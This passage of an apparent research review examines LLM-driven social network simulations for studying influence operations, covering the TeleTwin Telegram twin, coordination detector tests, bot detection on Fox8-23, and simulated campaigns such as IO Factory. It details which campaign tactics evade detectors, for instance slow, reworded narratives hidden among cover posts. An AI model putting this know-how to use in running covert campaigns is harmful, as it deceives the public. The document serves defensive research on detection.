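Yet when 436 people compared threads from three simulators with real ones, they failed to distinguish the OASIS thread in 61% of pairs. They did better than this figure suggests, because answers of "cannot distinguish" counted in the simulator's favour. For example, if seven people chose the real thread, three chose the generated one and five were unsure, the pair counted as not distinguished, although seven of the ten who chose were right. Even so, many readers evidently overlooked obvious repetition. Some may have been careless. Yu and colleagues had already excluded 79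 people who finished all eight of their pairs in under two minutes.

ThreadPDG, a simulator that Yu and colleagues built, did better on both tests. With GPT-5.4-mini it passed 8 to 11 of the twelve measures, depending on the subject, and readers could not tell its threads from real ones in 79% of pairs. But it plans each thread from a real discussion of the same post and copies that discussion's reply structure, and an invented event such as AuraSight's song contest has no such discussion.

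Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that readers miss usable clues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged one pair of replies at a time, as people did, and in most conditions it identified the real one at least as often as a majority vote of about six people.

### When a reader's verdict is enough

In a training exercise, the posts only need to be believable to the trainees, even if a classifier could recognise them as generated. Trainees may read hundreds of posts, so testing a few with other readers isn't enough. Williams and colleagues found that the more a model's texts resembled each other, the less human they tended to seem, most clearly in the election-date experiment. Readers may also notice when an account doesn't make sense as a whole. In *SimSpark* (2025), students more easily spotted simulated users who had no daily life, because their posts didn't fit their supposed careers and their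 moods swung widely.

Readers' judgments can also be a good enough test of realism for an experiment on deception, such as one that tests whether people believe a rumour more readily when several apparent strangers repeat it. If similar readers have accepted the posts as real, the participants probably will too. They may be less suspicious than the people in the experiments above, who were looking for generated text.

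Testing a coordination detector or predicting how an audience will react requires more than posts that convince readers, because a reader can judge whether a person might write a comment but not how often people would. Many readers accepted OASIS's threads even though the comments in them opened with agreement nearly six times as often as real ones. A simulated audience that agrees this often could make almost any campaign look persuasive.

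## Simulated posts as a test bed for detecting campaigns

To test a coordination detector, a researcher needs a campaign with known members and a realistic crowd to hide it in. A simulation can supply both. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) examined how far such a test can be trusted. They built a digital twin of part of Telegram. A digital twin is a simulation made from the data of a particular real system and checked against that system. They compared the twin with three months of real posts, then hid similar campaigns in both.

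### One hundred Telegram channels

Telegram is a messaging app with public channels that broadcast posts to their subscribers. Other channels can forward these posts, which then show their source. The platform moderates little and publishes no data about campaigns it has removed, so researchers have even fewer labelled examples than they do on X.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 channels posted between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Iran and Israel. In the twin, a language model plays 100 of the channels that covered the conflict. Another 20 channels belong to governments and state media, and the program replays their real posts at the original times, which is how news enters the simulation. Just over half of the 100 are pro-Russian, mainly because the researchers found many channels by following forwarded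 posts, and pro-Russian channels forward a lot of posts.

Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, writes the posts for every channel. Its prompt contains the channel's title, description and language, and eight of its posts from March to May. The researchers left out any political label, so a channel's stance has to come from its own words. They held back the posts from June to August for testing. That period includes the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, which began on 13 June.

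The simulation advances hour by hour. For each channel, the program first calculates the expected number of messages:

messages per active day × share of days active × share of the channel's messages posted at that hour

Suppose a channel posts 40 messages on an active day, is active on 90% of days and posts 5% of its messages between 9 and 10 in the morning. On average, it would post 1.8 messages in that hour. The researchers found that one call to the model produces a roughly fixed amount of text, so a busy channel needs several calls. The program divides 1.8 by 1.9 messages per call and multiplies by a correction of 1.25 to get an average of about 1.2 calls. In each call, the model sees up to 12 recent messages from the state outlets and from channels that this channel used to forward. The model can then write posts, forward some of the messages or do nothing.

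### Why stated rates failed

At first, the researchers tried to control forwarding through the prompt. In their test window, the real channels forwarded 11% of their messages. The simulated channels forwarded 2% when the prompt gave explicit numbers of posts and forwards, and 24% when the wording was softer.

Moving the forwarding rate into code worked much better. Before each call, the program draws a random number of forwards based on how often the real channel forwarded posts in the spring. If the channel in the example forwards 10% of its messages, it should forward 0.18 messages in that hour on average. If the model is called once in that hour, the program requests at least one forward about one time in six and none otherwise. The program discards any extra forwards, but the model still chooses which messages to forward. In the first run with this method, the simulated channels forwarded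 10% of their messages.

Stated rates, like Ng and Carley's numerical targets for sentiment, probably failed because the model writes only a message or two per call. It can't make 10% of two messages a forward, but it can forward one message or none. The prompt's wording still mattered a little. Forwarding fell to 4% when the researchers began making several calls per hour. It rose to 7%, against a real rate of 9%, after they adjusted the number of calls and asked for exactly the number of forwards drawn.

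The choice of topics was harder to control. In the first version, half of each channel's example posts were about the conflict where possible. In a calm period in May, 52% of the simulated messages were about the conflict, compared with 19% of the real ones. Matching the examples to each channel's real mix of topics lowered the simulated share to 40%. Adding the channel's usual share of conflict posts to the prompt left it at 42% and made the channels post about a fifth more than they should have. Examples had more influence than descriptions, as they did in Pagan and colleagues' experiments.

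### How closely the twin followed the war

For comparison, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built two simulations without a language model. The static one posts at each channel's usual rate and reuses the channel's posts from the spring. The reactive one does the same but posts faster when the state outlets post more.

| June to August 2025 | Twin | Reactive | Static | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real daily number of conflict posts | 0.86 | 0.64 | -0.08 | 1 |
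| Conflict posts on 13 June, relative to the median of the week before | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| Share of forwarded messages that at least four channels forwarded | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Most channels to forward one message | 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| AUC for telling simulated posts from real ones | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.5 |

The twin's figures come from a single run of the first version, which had too many conflict posts among its examples. The researchers ran the corrected version only for 1 to 24 June. Its first-day jump was 3.0-fold, and 55% of its messages were about the conflict, compared with 38% of real messages.

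No prompt mentioned a war or asked for more posts, but the model read about the war in the replayed messages and wrote about it. For the following week, the number of conflict posts stayed within about 25% of the real number each day. That is a success, but a correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not how far, so the twin could score 0.86 even though its first-day jump was about a fifth of the real size.

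The design may have made a tenfold jump impossible. The program sets the number of calls based on each channel's habits in the spring, and each call produces about one and a half messages on average and at most five, so total output could rise only a little over threefold. Half the messages were already about the conflict, so that share could at most double, which limits the rise in conflict posts to about sixfold. To simulate a sudden crisis, the program would also have to let channels become active more often.

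The comparison with the reactive baseline also somewhat favors the twin, because the baseline reuses posts from the spring. It can post more during a war but can barely shift its topics toward the war. A tougher baseline would raise the proportion of conflict posts whenever the state outlets did.

On forwarding, the twin was often worse than the simpler simulations. Its channels forwarded whatever looked important, while real channels tend to forward from a few habitual sources. As a result, the twin had 1,484 different forwarding links between channels, compared with 679 in the real network. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's own figures also show that the twin was worse at ranking channels by how widely other channels forward their posts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the real one, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for the simpler simulations. They nevertheless write that the twin identifies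 the network's most important channels better than those simulations do.

The simulated posts were easy to tell from real ones. A classifier that used only short sequences of characters reached an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. Real posts reused from the spring scored 0.66, because a post from April can't mention the events of June. A fair target for the twin's text is therefore about 0.66 rather than 0.5, and its score is still far above that.

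### Campaigns hidden among real channels

For the detection test, the researchers invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels and inserted them into two weeks of real data. Each campaign channel imitated the writing style of a real one and posted ten ordinary messages a day as cover. It also posted the campaign's narrative, usually four times a day. All the narratives were fictional, such as one that accused an invented relief group of diverting aid convoys.

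The researchers created 20 kinds of campaign and generated each one three times. Five detectors then ranked the campaign channels and up to 195 real channels by how coordinated they looked.

| Detector | What it looks for | AUC when the campaign had this feature | AUC when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same words within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | The same link within an hour | 1.00 | 0.48–0.51 |
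| Synchrony | Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Posts that share many words | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.63–0.98 for reworded posts |
| Similar meaning | Posts that make the same point, even in different languages | 1.00 at four narrative posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

The first three detectors work only on campaigns that leave the trace they look for. The detector that looks for posts with similar meanings did much better. It can compare English posts with Russian ones, so it found campaigns that mixed the two languages as easily as other campaigns.

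The detectors turn matches into a score in two steps. If two channels have c matching pairs of posts and have written n₁ and n₂ posts in total, the strength of their tie is:

c / √(n₁ × n₂)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, big news channels would top the list because they publish so many posts about the same events.

To see what a campaign might score, suppose that each narrative post matches one post in each other campaign channel and that the cover posts match nothing. With ten cover posts and four narrative posts a day, a channel writes 98 posts a week, 28 of them about the narrative. Each tie is then 28/98, or 0.29, and ties to five other campaign channels give a score of 1.43. The campaign would stand out clearly, because the real channels that the twin imitates had a median score of 0.14 and 90% of them scored below 0.44.

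At one narrative post a day, the calculation uses 7 matches among 77 posts, so each tie is 0.09 and the score is 0.45, about the same as the top tenth of ordinary channels. The actual results were similar. For slow campaigns with reworded posts, the AUC was 0.94, which means that a typical campaign channel still ranked below 6% of the real ones, or about 12 channels. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average. In the slow campaigns where each channel restated the claim in its own voice, the AUC was 0.87, and the top ten usually contained no campaign channels.

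Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also flag many real channels. To find 80% of the channels in that last campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, or about 32 real channels for every eight it caught from the campaign. It flagged about 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector of similar wording had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. Some of these groups are too small to give reliable rates, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements do post similar things.

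The test might have made detection too easy because Qwen wrote all the cover posts in response to the same day's headlines, so the campaign channels could have resembled each other even without a shared narrative. This effect seems to have been small, since the slow campaigns used the same kind of cover and the detector still struggled to find them.

### Why the detectors failed inside the twin

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added campaign channels to the twin, including a campaign of reworded posts, a kind the meaning-based detector had always found in real data. In two runs, that detector's AUC was 0.61 and 0.58. The detector of similar wording did about as well, at 0.63 and 0.60, and the other three detectors were at or below chance. To find 80% of the campaign channels, the meaning-based detector also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 non-campaign channels.

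Part of the problem was the number of cover posts. In the twin, each campaign channel posted as often as the real channel whose style it imitated, which meant an average of 45.5 cover posts a day. Under the same assumptions as before, two such channels would have 28 matches among about 346 posts each, giving a tie of 0.08 and a score of 0.40. More than a tenth of real channels would score higher.

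The twin's ordinary channels were a bigger problem. Their median score was 6.1, over 40 times the real figure of 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 22.9. A score of 6.1 requires five ties averaging 1.22. For a tie of that strength, two channels with 346 posts each would need about 420 matching pairs in a week, which is possible only because one post can match several others. By this measure, the twin's ordinary channels look far more coordinated than a deliberate campaign does among real channels.

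The cover posts came from the same model, so they must have matched many ordinary posts too. That would explain why the campaign channels ranked near the middle, with an AUC of about 0.6, rather than at the bottom. The researchers consider the background much more important than the extra cover. The sums above suggest that either alone could have hidden the campaign. A run with only ten cover posts a day would help to separate their effects.

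In runs where ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its narrative. None did when the posts were hidden. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that detectors are especially likely to mistake persuaded channels for members of the campaign. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. In each run with reworded posts, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the narrative, but it also flagged over half of all ordinary channels, so it would have flagged about eight of the 15 by chance.

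### Where the sameness comes from

The twin's simulated channels all run on one model and react to the same state outlets. Neither fact is likely to fully explain their similarity, since real channels also follow the same news. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a more general tendency of language models to act as an "average persona", varying less than real people do.

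The choice of model strongly affects the text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* used five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters and rotated the personas among them. From wording alone, a classifier could identify the model behind an agent 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the model and only about 2% of the time for the persona. Personas clearly affect the wording, but when one model writes for every account, all the accounts also share that model's style.

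Using several models should make the background more varied, but it also makes engagement depend partly on which model writes a post. In the same experiments, posts by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, attracted 1.42 times their fair share of comments. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss and 8.9 when run on Magistral-Small, a model from Mistral. With four models in the network, the choice of model explained 32% of the variation in comments per post, while the persona explained 6%. If a researcher ran the operators on gpt-oss and the ordinary users on Magistral, the campaign would look engaging whatever its message was. Rotating the models between runs, as this study did, would reveal the problem.

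Writing more personas doesn't seem to capture much more of the variety among real people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, politics and hobbies. The models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. They measured coverage, the share of real people who had a simulated person about as close to them as their nearest human neighbours. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across models and rose only slightly as the number of personas increased from 50 to 1,100.

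Extra training for role-play reduced coverage further. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on characters from literature scored 0.16, down from 0.47, and gave the middle answer to 84% of the questions. The prompts may account for some of the clustering, because every persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. But when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the real participants, its answers still fell into separate clusters.

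The results also depended on the task. The same role-play version of Llama gave a wider range of answers than the original when judging moral dilemmas. A personality test therefore can't show how varied a model's posts will be, so that variety has to be measured directly in the posts.

Similar patterns appear on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that its communities are more uniform internally than Reddit's and less distinct from each other. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared the 200 most distinctive words of each topic and found that two topics shared, on average, 34% of their combined words on Moltbook and 22% on Reddit. Some of this overlap comes from agents that post in many communities. Once the researchers accounted for those agents, Moltbook's communities may have been more distinctive than Reddit's.

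The most useful check before testing a detector on a simulated campaign is to run the detector on the simulated accounts without the campaign and compare their scores with those of real accounts. TeleTwin's background accounts would have failed this check, but checking their posts one at a time would have missed the problem.

### Simulated bots among real people

Inserting generated accounts into real data keeps the surrounding posts real, but the real users can't respond to the generated accounts. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a network of malicious bots on Reddit, has this limitation. It combined 1,907 real accounts from six news forums with 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini. The bots had to spread false stories about topics such as the war in Ukraine while also posting about other news. The prompt included an instruction to imitate the sentence pattern of a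 sample comment, which was meant to make the bots' comments less uniform.

The researchers trained and tested 11 detection methods on this dataset and on five older ones from Twitter. A method that used only text classified 50.8% of the accounts in this dataset correctly, compared with 70% to 96% in the four older datasets where they could run it. About 66% of the accounts in this dataset were human, so a program that labeled every account human would have been right about 66% of the time.

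Qiao and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the bots' text is nearly impossible to distinguish from human writing. The 50.8% mainly shows that a text method from 2019 failed on new bots. When GPT-4 Turbo judged accounts by their text, it was right 71% of the time after seeing five examples, but only 39% of the time without examples.

The best method used the network of replies and reached 89.9%. But all the human comments predate the bots, so no human in the dataset replies to a bot. A detector given the reply network can learn this pattern and use it to find the bots, a flaw that Qiao and colleagues point out themselves. When they reversed some of the links to imitate humans replying to bots, the accuracy of two network methods fell at first, then recovered as they reversed more.

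The flaw may be less serious than it sounds, since people don't often reply to bots. In comparable samples from three real datasets, replies and other links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of all links. Still, a persuasive campaign gets replies from real people, and a dataset without such replies can't be used to test whether a network detector would find such a campaign.

The campaigns TeleTwin placed in real data have the same limitation, because no real channel could forward or repeat them. TeleTwin's simulated channels could respond, but they were too alike for the test to work. A real background is better for testing detectors that compare wording or meaning, because the variety of ordinary posts matters most. Testing a detector that relies on how people respond to a campaign requires a simulated audience, which needs to be checked first.

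### From generated posts to real accounts

A detector trained on simulated bots is useful only if it also finds real ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues, whose imitations of Reddit and Telegram users were described earlier, tested this on Fox8-23, a set of real accounts.

The set comes from *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when refusing a request and that some operators had posted by mistake. Some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that did so and found strong signs that they belonged to one network, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency. For comparison, they added 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT.

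Trokhymovych and colleagues trained several detectors on pairs of messages, one written by a real person and the other a model's imitation of it. They compared these with detectors trained on other collections and with methods that need no training on generated posts. The table gives the AUC for some of them.

| Detector | Single messages, the study's own data | Single messages, Fox8-23 | Whole accounts, Fox8-23 |
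|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained on imitations of users | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on imitations of users | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained mostly on reworded posts | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| OSM-Det, trained on another collection | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| GECScore, which needs no such training | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The two XLM-RoBERTa detectors start from the same base model, so their results probably differ mainly because of the posts they were trained on. The detector trained on reworded posts scored 0.97 on data of that kind but did little better than chance on single messages from Fox8-23. Having a model reply to a conversation as a particular user seems to produce better training data than having it paraphrase existing posts.

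Even the best detectors did much worse on single messages from the real accounts than on the study's own data. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because over a third of the real bots' tweets were retweets or quotes, so not everything they posted came from a model. Length also matters, since in the study's own data the XLM-RoBERTa detector's AUC was 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150.

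Averaging a detector's scores over all of an account's messages makes detection much easier. If the messages were independent and the scores followed a bell curve, averaging 20 messages would raise an AUC of 0.72 to more than 0.99. The mBERT detector reached about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. Messages from the same account are not independent, since a detector that misclassifies one of them will probably misclassify others.

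Averaging can also magnify differences that have nothing to do with bots. Suppose a detector gives posts about cryptocurrency slightly higher scores than other posts. The difference would hardly matter for a single message, but the bots in Fox8-23 wrote about cryptocurrency repeatedly, so over 200 messages it could separate them from the human accounts almost perfectly. A better comparison group would be real people who discussed cryptocurrency in the same months.

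La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, took detectors trained on older collections of real bots and applied them, without retraining, to a simulated campaign. They argue that this is a realistic test because in practice detectors will be used on campaigns unlike those in their training data.

Generated posts seem to be useful training data for finding real bots, at least of the kind in Fox8-23. Those bots were relatively easy to spot because they had posted a chatbot's refusals, and they date from 2023, when models wrote less convincingly. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that score well on them may perform badly against the more advanced bots now on social media.

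## Simulated campaigns and how their audiences respond

To find out how operators organise, which tactics spread and whether anyone changes their mind, researchers have to run a whole simulated campaign with an audience that can respond.

Some results describe how a campaign operates, for example whether operators repost each other more once they know who their teammates are. Researchers can check this in the simulator's logs, at least for the model they used. Other results estimate persuasion, such as how far a campaign lowers trust in the government, and their accuracy depends on how closely the simulated audience responds like real people.

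### Operators who know their teammates

Orlando and colleagues looked mainly at how operators organise. The ten operators in their simulation promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they know at the start. The other 40 agents, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, have profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Llama 3.3 70B plays every agent for 50 rounds.

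The researchers tested the operators in three settings. In the first, each operator knew the common goal but not who else was pursuing it. In the second, the prompt also named the operator's teammates. In the third and most organised setting, the operators also met every five rounds to review how their posts had done. Each proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent merged these into five shared strategies. The researchers ran each setting three times. A round took about an hour to compute, so the nine runs must have taken around 450 hours.

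| Measure | Common goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

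A link exists if one operator has reposted or commented on another's posts, and density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten operators can form 90 links, counting each direction separately. The number of links rose from about 67 to 80 because the operators knew who their teammates were.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as planning together. That is true of the links, but operators who knew their teammates had already formed most of the possible links, so planning could add little. Planning mattered more for the other measures, which had more room to rise. Knowing teammates produced less than half of the total gain in hashtag use and in the overlap of reposts, and about 60% of the gain in reposts by ordinary users. The hashtag figures are also very uncertain. The 42% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation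 of 19 percentage points, so the whole rise to 54% could be chance.

It is also unclear how much of the extra reposting came from naming the teammates alone. The main text says that operators received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but an appendix says that the prompt naming the teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination". If so, some of the extra reposting came from following those instructions. The appendix also says that a random draw determined which actions took place, although the main text describes the agents as choosing for themselves. The agents' recorded reasons for reposting, such as "it strongly supports my teammate's message", suggest that the model at least chose which posts to share. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom operators support than about how often they act.

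The most interesting result may be how much the operators coordinated before they knew about each other. Other operators' posts made up 82% of their reposts, compared with the 18% expected if they had picked accounts at random. They presumably recognised posts that praised their candidate and used their hashtag. Placeholder posts would have given them nothing to recognise, so this finding depends on the text.

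The similarity of their posts is less informative. Posts by operators who didn't know their teammates had a similarity score of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users, so planning can't be the main cause. One model wrote all the operators' posts from nearly identical prompts, which would make the posts sound alike anyway. Orlando and colleagues consider the high similarity a distinctive feature of coordinated behaviour. To support that, they would need to compare the operators with ten unconnected fans of the same candidate, who would also post about him a lot.

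In their meetings, the operators settled on strategies such as boosting posts that had done well, promoting each other and repeating key phrases. The researchers note that these closely match the strategies of real campaigns. But, as with the echo chambers that Larooij and Törnberg discuss, the model may just be reproducing material from its training data about real campaigns and marketing.

More than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag within ten exposures, while opponents needed more. However, adoption included reposting an operator's message and using the hashtag to complain, and Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't imply agreement. They measured how the campaign spread but didn't measure whether anyone's opinion of the candidate changed.

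### A campaign in ten phases

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, did try to measure changes in belief, and on a much larger scale. Their main simulations have 10,000 ordinary users, whom they call civilians, and 1,000 operators. Google's Gemma 4 31B controls the agents, and the platform is OASIS, the simulator described earlier.

A campaign goes through ten phases. In the earlier example, the campaign tries to convince a coastal town that a desalination plant will kill its fishery. During reconnaissance, the operators study the residents and how they are connected. They then design narratives about the fishery with a manager, an agent that has no public account. In the infrastructure phase, they set up their accounts and build a presence without mentioning the plant.

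The first posts about the plant appear during content production. Operators then relay each other's material, which can disguise its origin (laundering), and join residents' existing conversations (integration). They spread the message as widely as possible (amplification), then step back while their posts circulate (absorption). The manager reviews the results and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase (adaptation). The last phase, evaluation, records the outcome.

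At each step, the model chooses an action from those that the current phase allows. If the action needs text, the model writes it in a second call. Code checks every action before carrying it out. Because the two calls are separate, a researcher could test how much the writing matters by replacing only the model that writes. Olejnik and colleagues don't report such a test. In preliminary runs, they found that the system also works with Qwen and GLM models, but that the narratives may be more or less specific.

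The researchers measured a campaign's effect by running each simulation twice, with and without the operators and manager. Every civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for each belief. If average trust in Russia rises from 5.00 to 5.20 with the campaign and from 5.00 to 5.07 without it, the campaign's effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.13.

They ran 13 such pairs for a campaign that promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another 13 for a campaign against public institutions.

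| Belief | Average effect (0–10 scale) | Exposures evaluated | Exposures that changed a score | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | +0.132 | about 495,000 | 29% | 1.0% |
| Trust in Russia | +0.130 | about 495,000 | 34% | 2.9% |
| Trust in public institutions | -0.336 | about 597,000 | 90% | 42.6% |

All three beliefs moved in the intended direction, by between 1.3% and 3.4% of the scale. These results don't show whether people's trust in institutions is easier to change than their views on insects, because the first campaign was split between two topics, and "public institutions" is broad enough to include posts about schools, courts or the police. The 42.6% also has no baseline, because the researchers didn't count topics in the runs without operators, and some of those posts might have appeared anyway.

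### What changes a simulated mind

A civilian's score changes only when the civilian encounters a post, an LLM judge evaluates it and a formula converts the judge's scores into a change of belief:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

Suppose a resident sees a post supporting the belief that the plant will kill the fishery. The judge gives it a persuasiveness of 0.6. The resident's trust in the account is 0.5, and her personal weight, which represents how easily she changes her mind, is 0.8. She hasn't seen the post before, so repetition is 1. The update rate is 0.1, the direction is +1 because the post supports the belief, and the judge's confidence is 0.9. The change is:

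0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.0216

A score of 5 therefore becomes 5.0216. Six such posts per person would have as large an effect as the one for Russia or for insects. In the runs, the program evaluated about 50 exposures per civilian in the first campaign and 60 in the second.

Persuasiveness, direction and confidence come from the judge and depend on what the operators write, but the researchers set the update rate themselves. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 would double every change and roughly double the final effect, even if the posts stayed the same. The statistical significance of the results shows that the simulator reliably produces the effect, but it doesn't remove this dependence on the update rate. A reliable effect is unsurprising when 1,000 operators push in one direction and the formula moves people in whichever direction a post points.

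The formula also guarantees that a campaign that has a model reword its message will beat one that pastes the same post, whether or not real people respond that way. Each time a civilian sees the same post again, the repetition factor shrinks by a fixed proportion, down to a minimum. If it halves each time and we ignore the minimum, seeing one post ten times would raise the civilian's score by 0.043. Seeing ten differently worded posts that make the same claim would raise it by 0.216, five times as much, because each counts as new.

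The formula barely accounts for how well a post suits a particular reader. As Olejnik and colleagues describe it, the judge compares the post with a definition of the belief, and readers differ only in their trust, personal weight and previous exposure. An argument about fishing jobs would get the same persuasiveness score whether or not the reader worked in fishing. Tailoring messages to their audience is supposed to be one of the main advantages of using a language model, but this part of the simulation can't test it.

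Olejnik and colleagues write that the judge's scores aren't ground truth and that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They present the system mainly as a way to make assumptions explicit. It does that well, because a researcher can trace any change in belief to the post that caused it, and a critic can see which number to dispute.

### Starting, boosting and countering a narrative

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) compares three tactics. In narrative release, the operators introduce a new claim through ordinary posts and replies. In narrative support, they identify the dominant claim in the discussion and boost it with posts, replies, likes and reposts. In counter-narrative reaction, they also identify the dominant claim, but they reply to posts making that claim and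 put forward an opposing one.

They used a simulator that Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation*. The simulator uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the text and chooses ordinary users' actions from a table of probabilities, which depend on the type of user and the user's last action. For example, after reading a post, a lurker might have a 1% chance of replying and a debater a 30% chance. The 2025 paper describes how to launch a campaign but doesn't measure the effect on its audience.

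In the comparison of tactics, each network had 1,000 agents, and operators made up between 4% and 45% of them. The researchers ran every setting five times and also did runs with no operators. Reach is the share of ordinary users who read at least one message from an operator.

| Tactic and topic | Reach | Agreement with the narrative, no operators | Agreement with the narrative, with operators |
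|---|---|---|---|
| Release (immigration) | Low and variable with few operators, above 80% with 30% operators | Fell | Fell more slowly with few operators, rose with many |
| Support (China, Europe and the US) | Typically above 80%, even with few operators | Rose | Rose slightly more |
| Countering (war in Ukraine) | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% operators | Rose | Fell at every level |

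The researchers conclude that countering a narrative worked best in the conditions they tested, but they warn that each tactic was tested on a different topic. This seriously limits the comparison, because Gemini may change its answers about the war in Ukraine more readily than its answers about China. A popular narrative also has more room to fall than to rise, which would favour countering over support even on the same topic. Separating these explanations would require testing all three tactics on all three topics.

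The result on reach concerns how the tactics work and depends less on the topic. Operators who join active discussions need fewer accounts to be seen, which is plausible on real platforms too. However, the experiment holds only the number of accounts constant, and these operators may also have sent more messages. In narrative release, operators take turns like everyone else, while in the other two tactics they react whenever a suitable post appears.

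The wording of the posts probably had little effect on reach, because ordinary users' next actions come from the probability table rather than the model. Wording matters far more for the results on belief. To measure belief, the researchers gave a model the user's persona and every post the user had read so far, then asked it five questions about whether the narrative was true, once before the campaign and at four points during it. Unlike the formula in IO Factory, this method allows an argument to persuade one persona and not another. But it measures how a model answers after reading many posts, and a model that tends to exaggerate its personas may also exaggerate how much they change their minds.

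One of the study's measures of belief change can miss large changes. The researchers scale the five answers to sum to one, then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If someone moved from 0.2 to 0.8 on all five questions, the scaled answers would be 0.2 each both before and after, so the measured change would be zero. The conclusions about the tactics are based on plots of average agreement, which don't have this flaw.

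The share of accounts run by operators ranges from 4% in the lowest case to 9% in IO Factory and 20% in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. Even 4% would be very high for a whole platform. The accounts Linvill and Warren identified were a tiny fraction of those on X. Such shares are more plausible among accounts replying to a single news story, so the results may apply better to a small, heavily targeted discussion than to a national audience.

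### When a model is the judge

Several of these studies use one language model to evaluate what another has written. In the 2025 simulator paper, for example, Buitrago López and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 posts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a five-point scale, the posts averaged 4.41 for natural language and 4.54 for consistency with the user's profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't rate any real posts, so we can't tell whether 4.41 is good. Real posts, with their typos and half-finished thoughts, might well score lower.

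The judge also rated operators' posts as more engaging than the average post, 3.95 compared with 3.26. This might mean that the operators would attract more attention from real people, or equally that one Gemini model detected that the other had followed instructions to be provocative.

Judges can disagree widely about the same text. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) simulated the comments under trending topics on a platform like Weibo, with attackers who troll, spread rumours or stir up resentment against society. Three models rated, from 0 to 1, how well malicious comments written by TrendSim's attackers, GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and a human expert would escape detection.

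| Who wrote the comments | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by GLM-4 | Rated by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| TrendSim's attackers | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Human expert | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 rated TrendSim's attackers more than twice as well hidden as its own comments, while Llama 3 rated the two almost the same. Zhang and colleagues write that attacks by models and agents can be harder to detect than attacks by humans. However, the average scores of TrendSim and the human expert differ by only 0.002, and two of the three judges put the human very slightly ahead.

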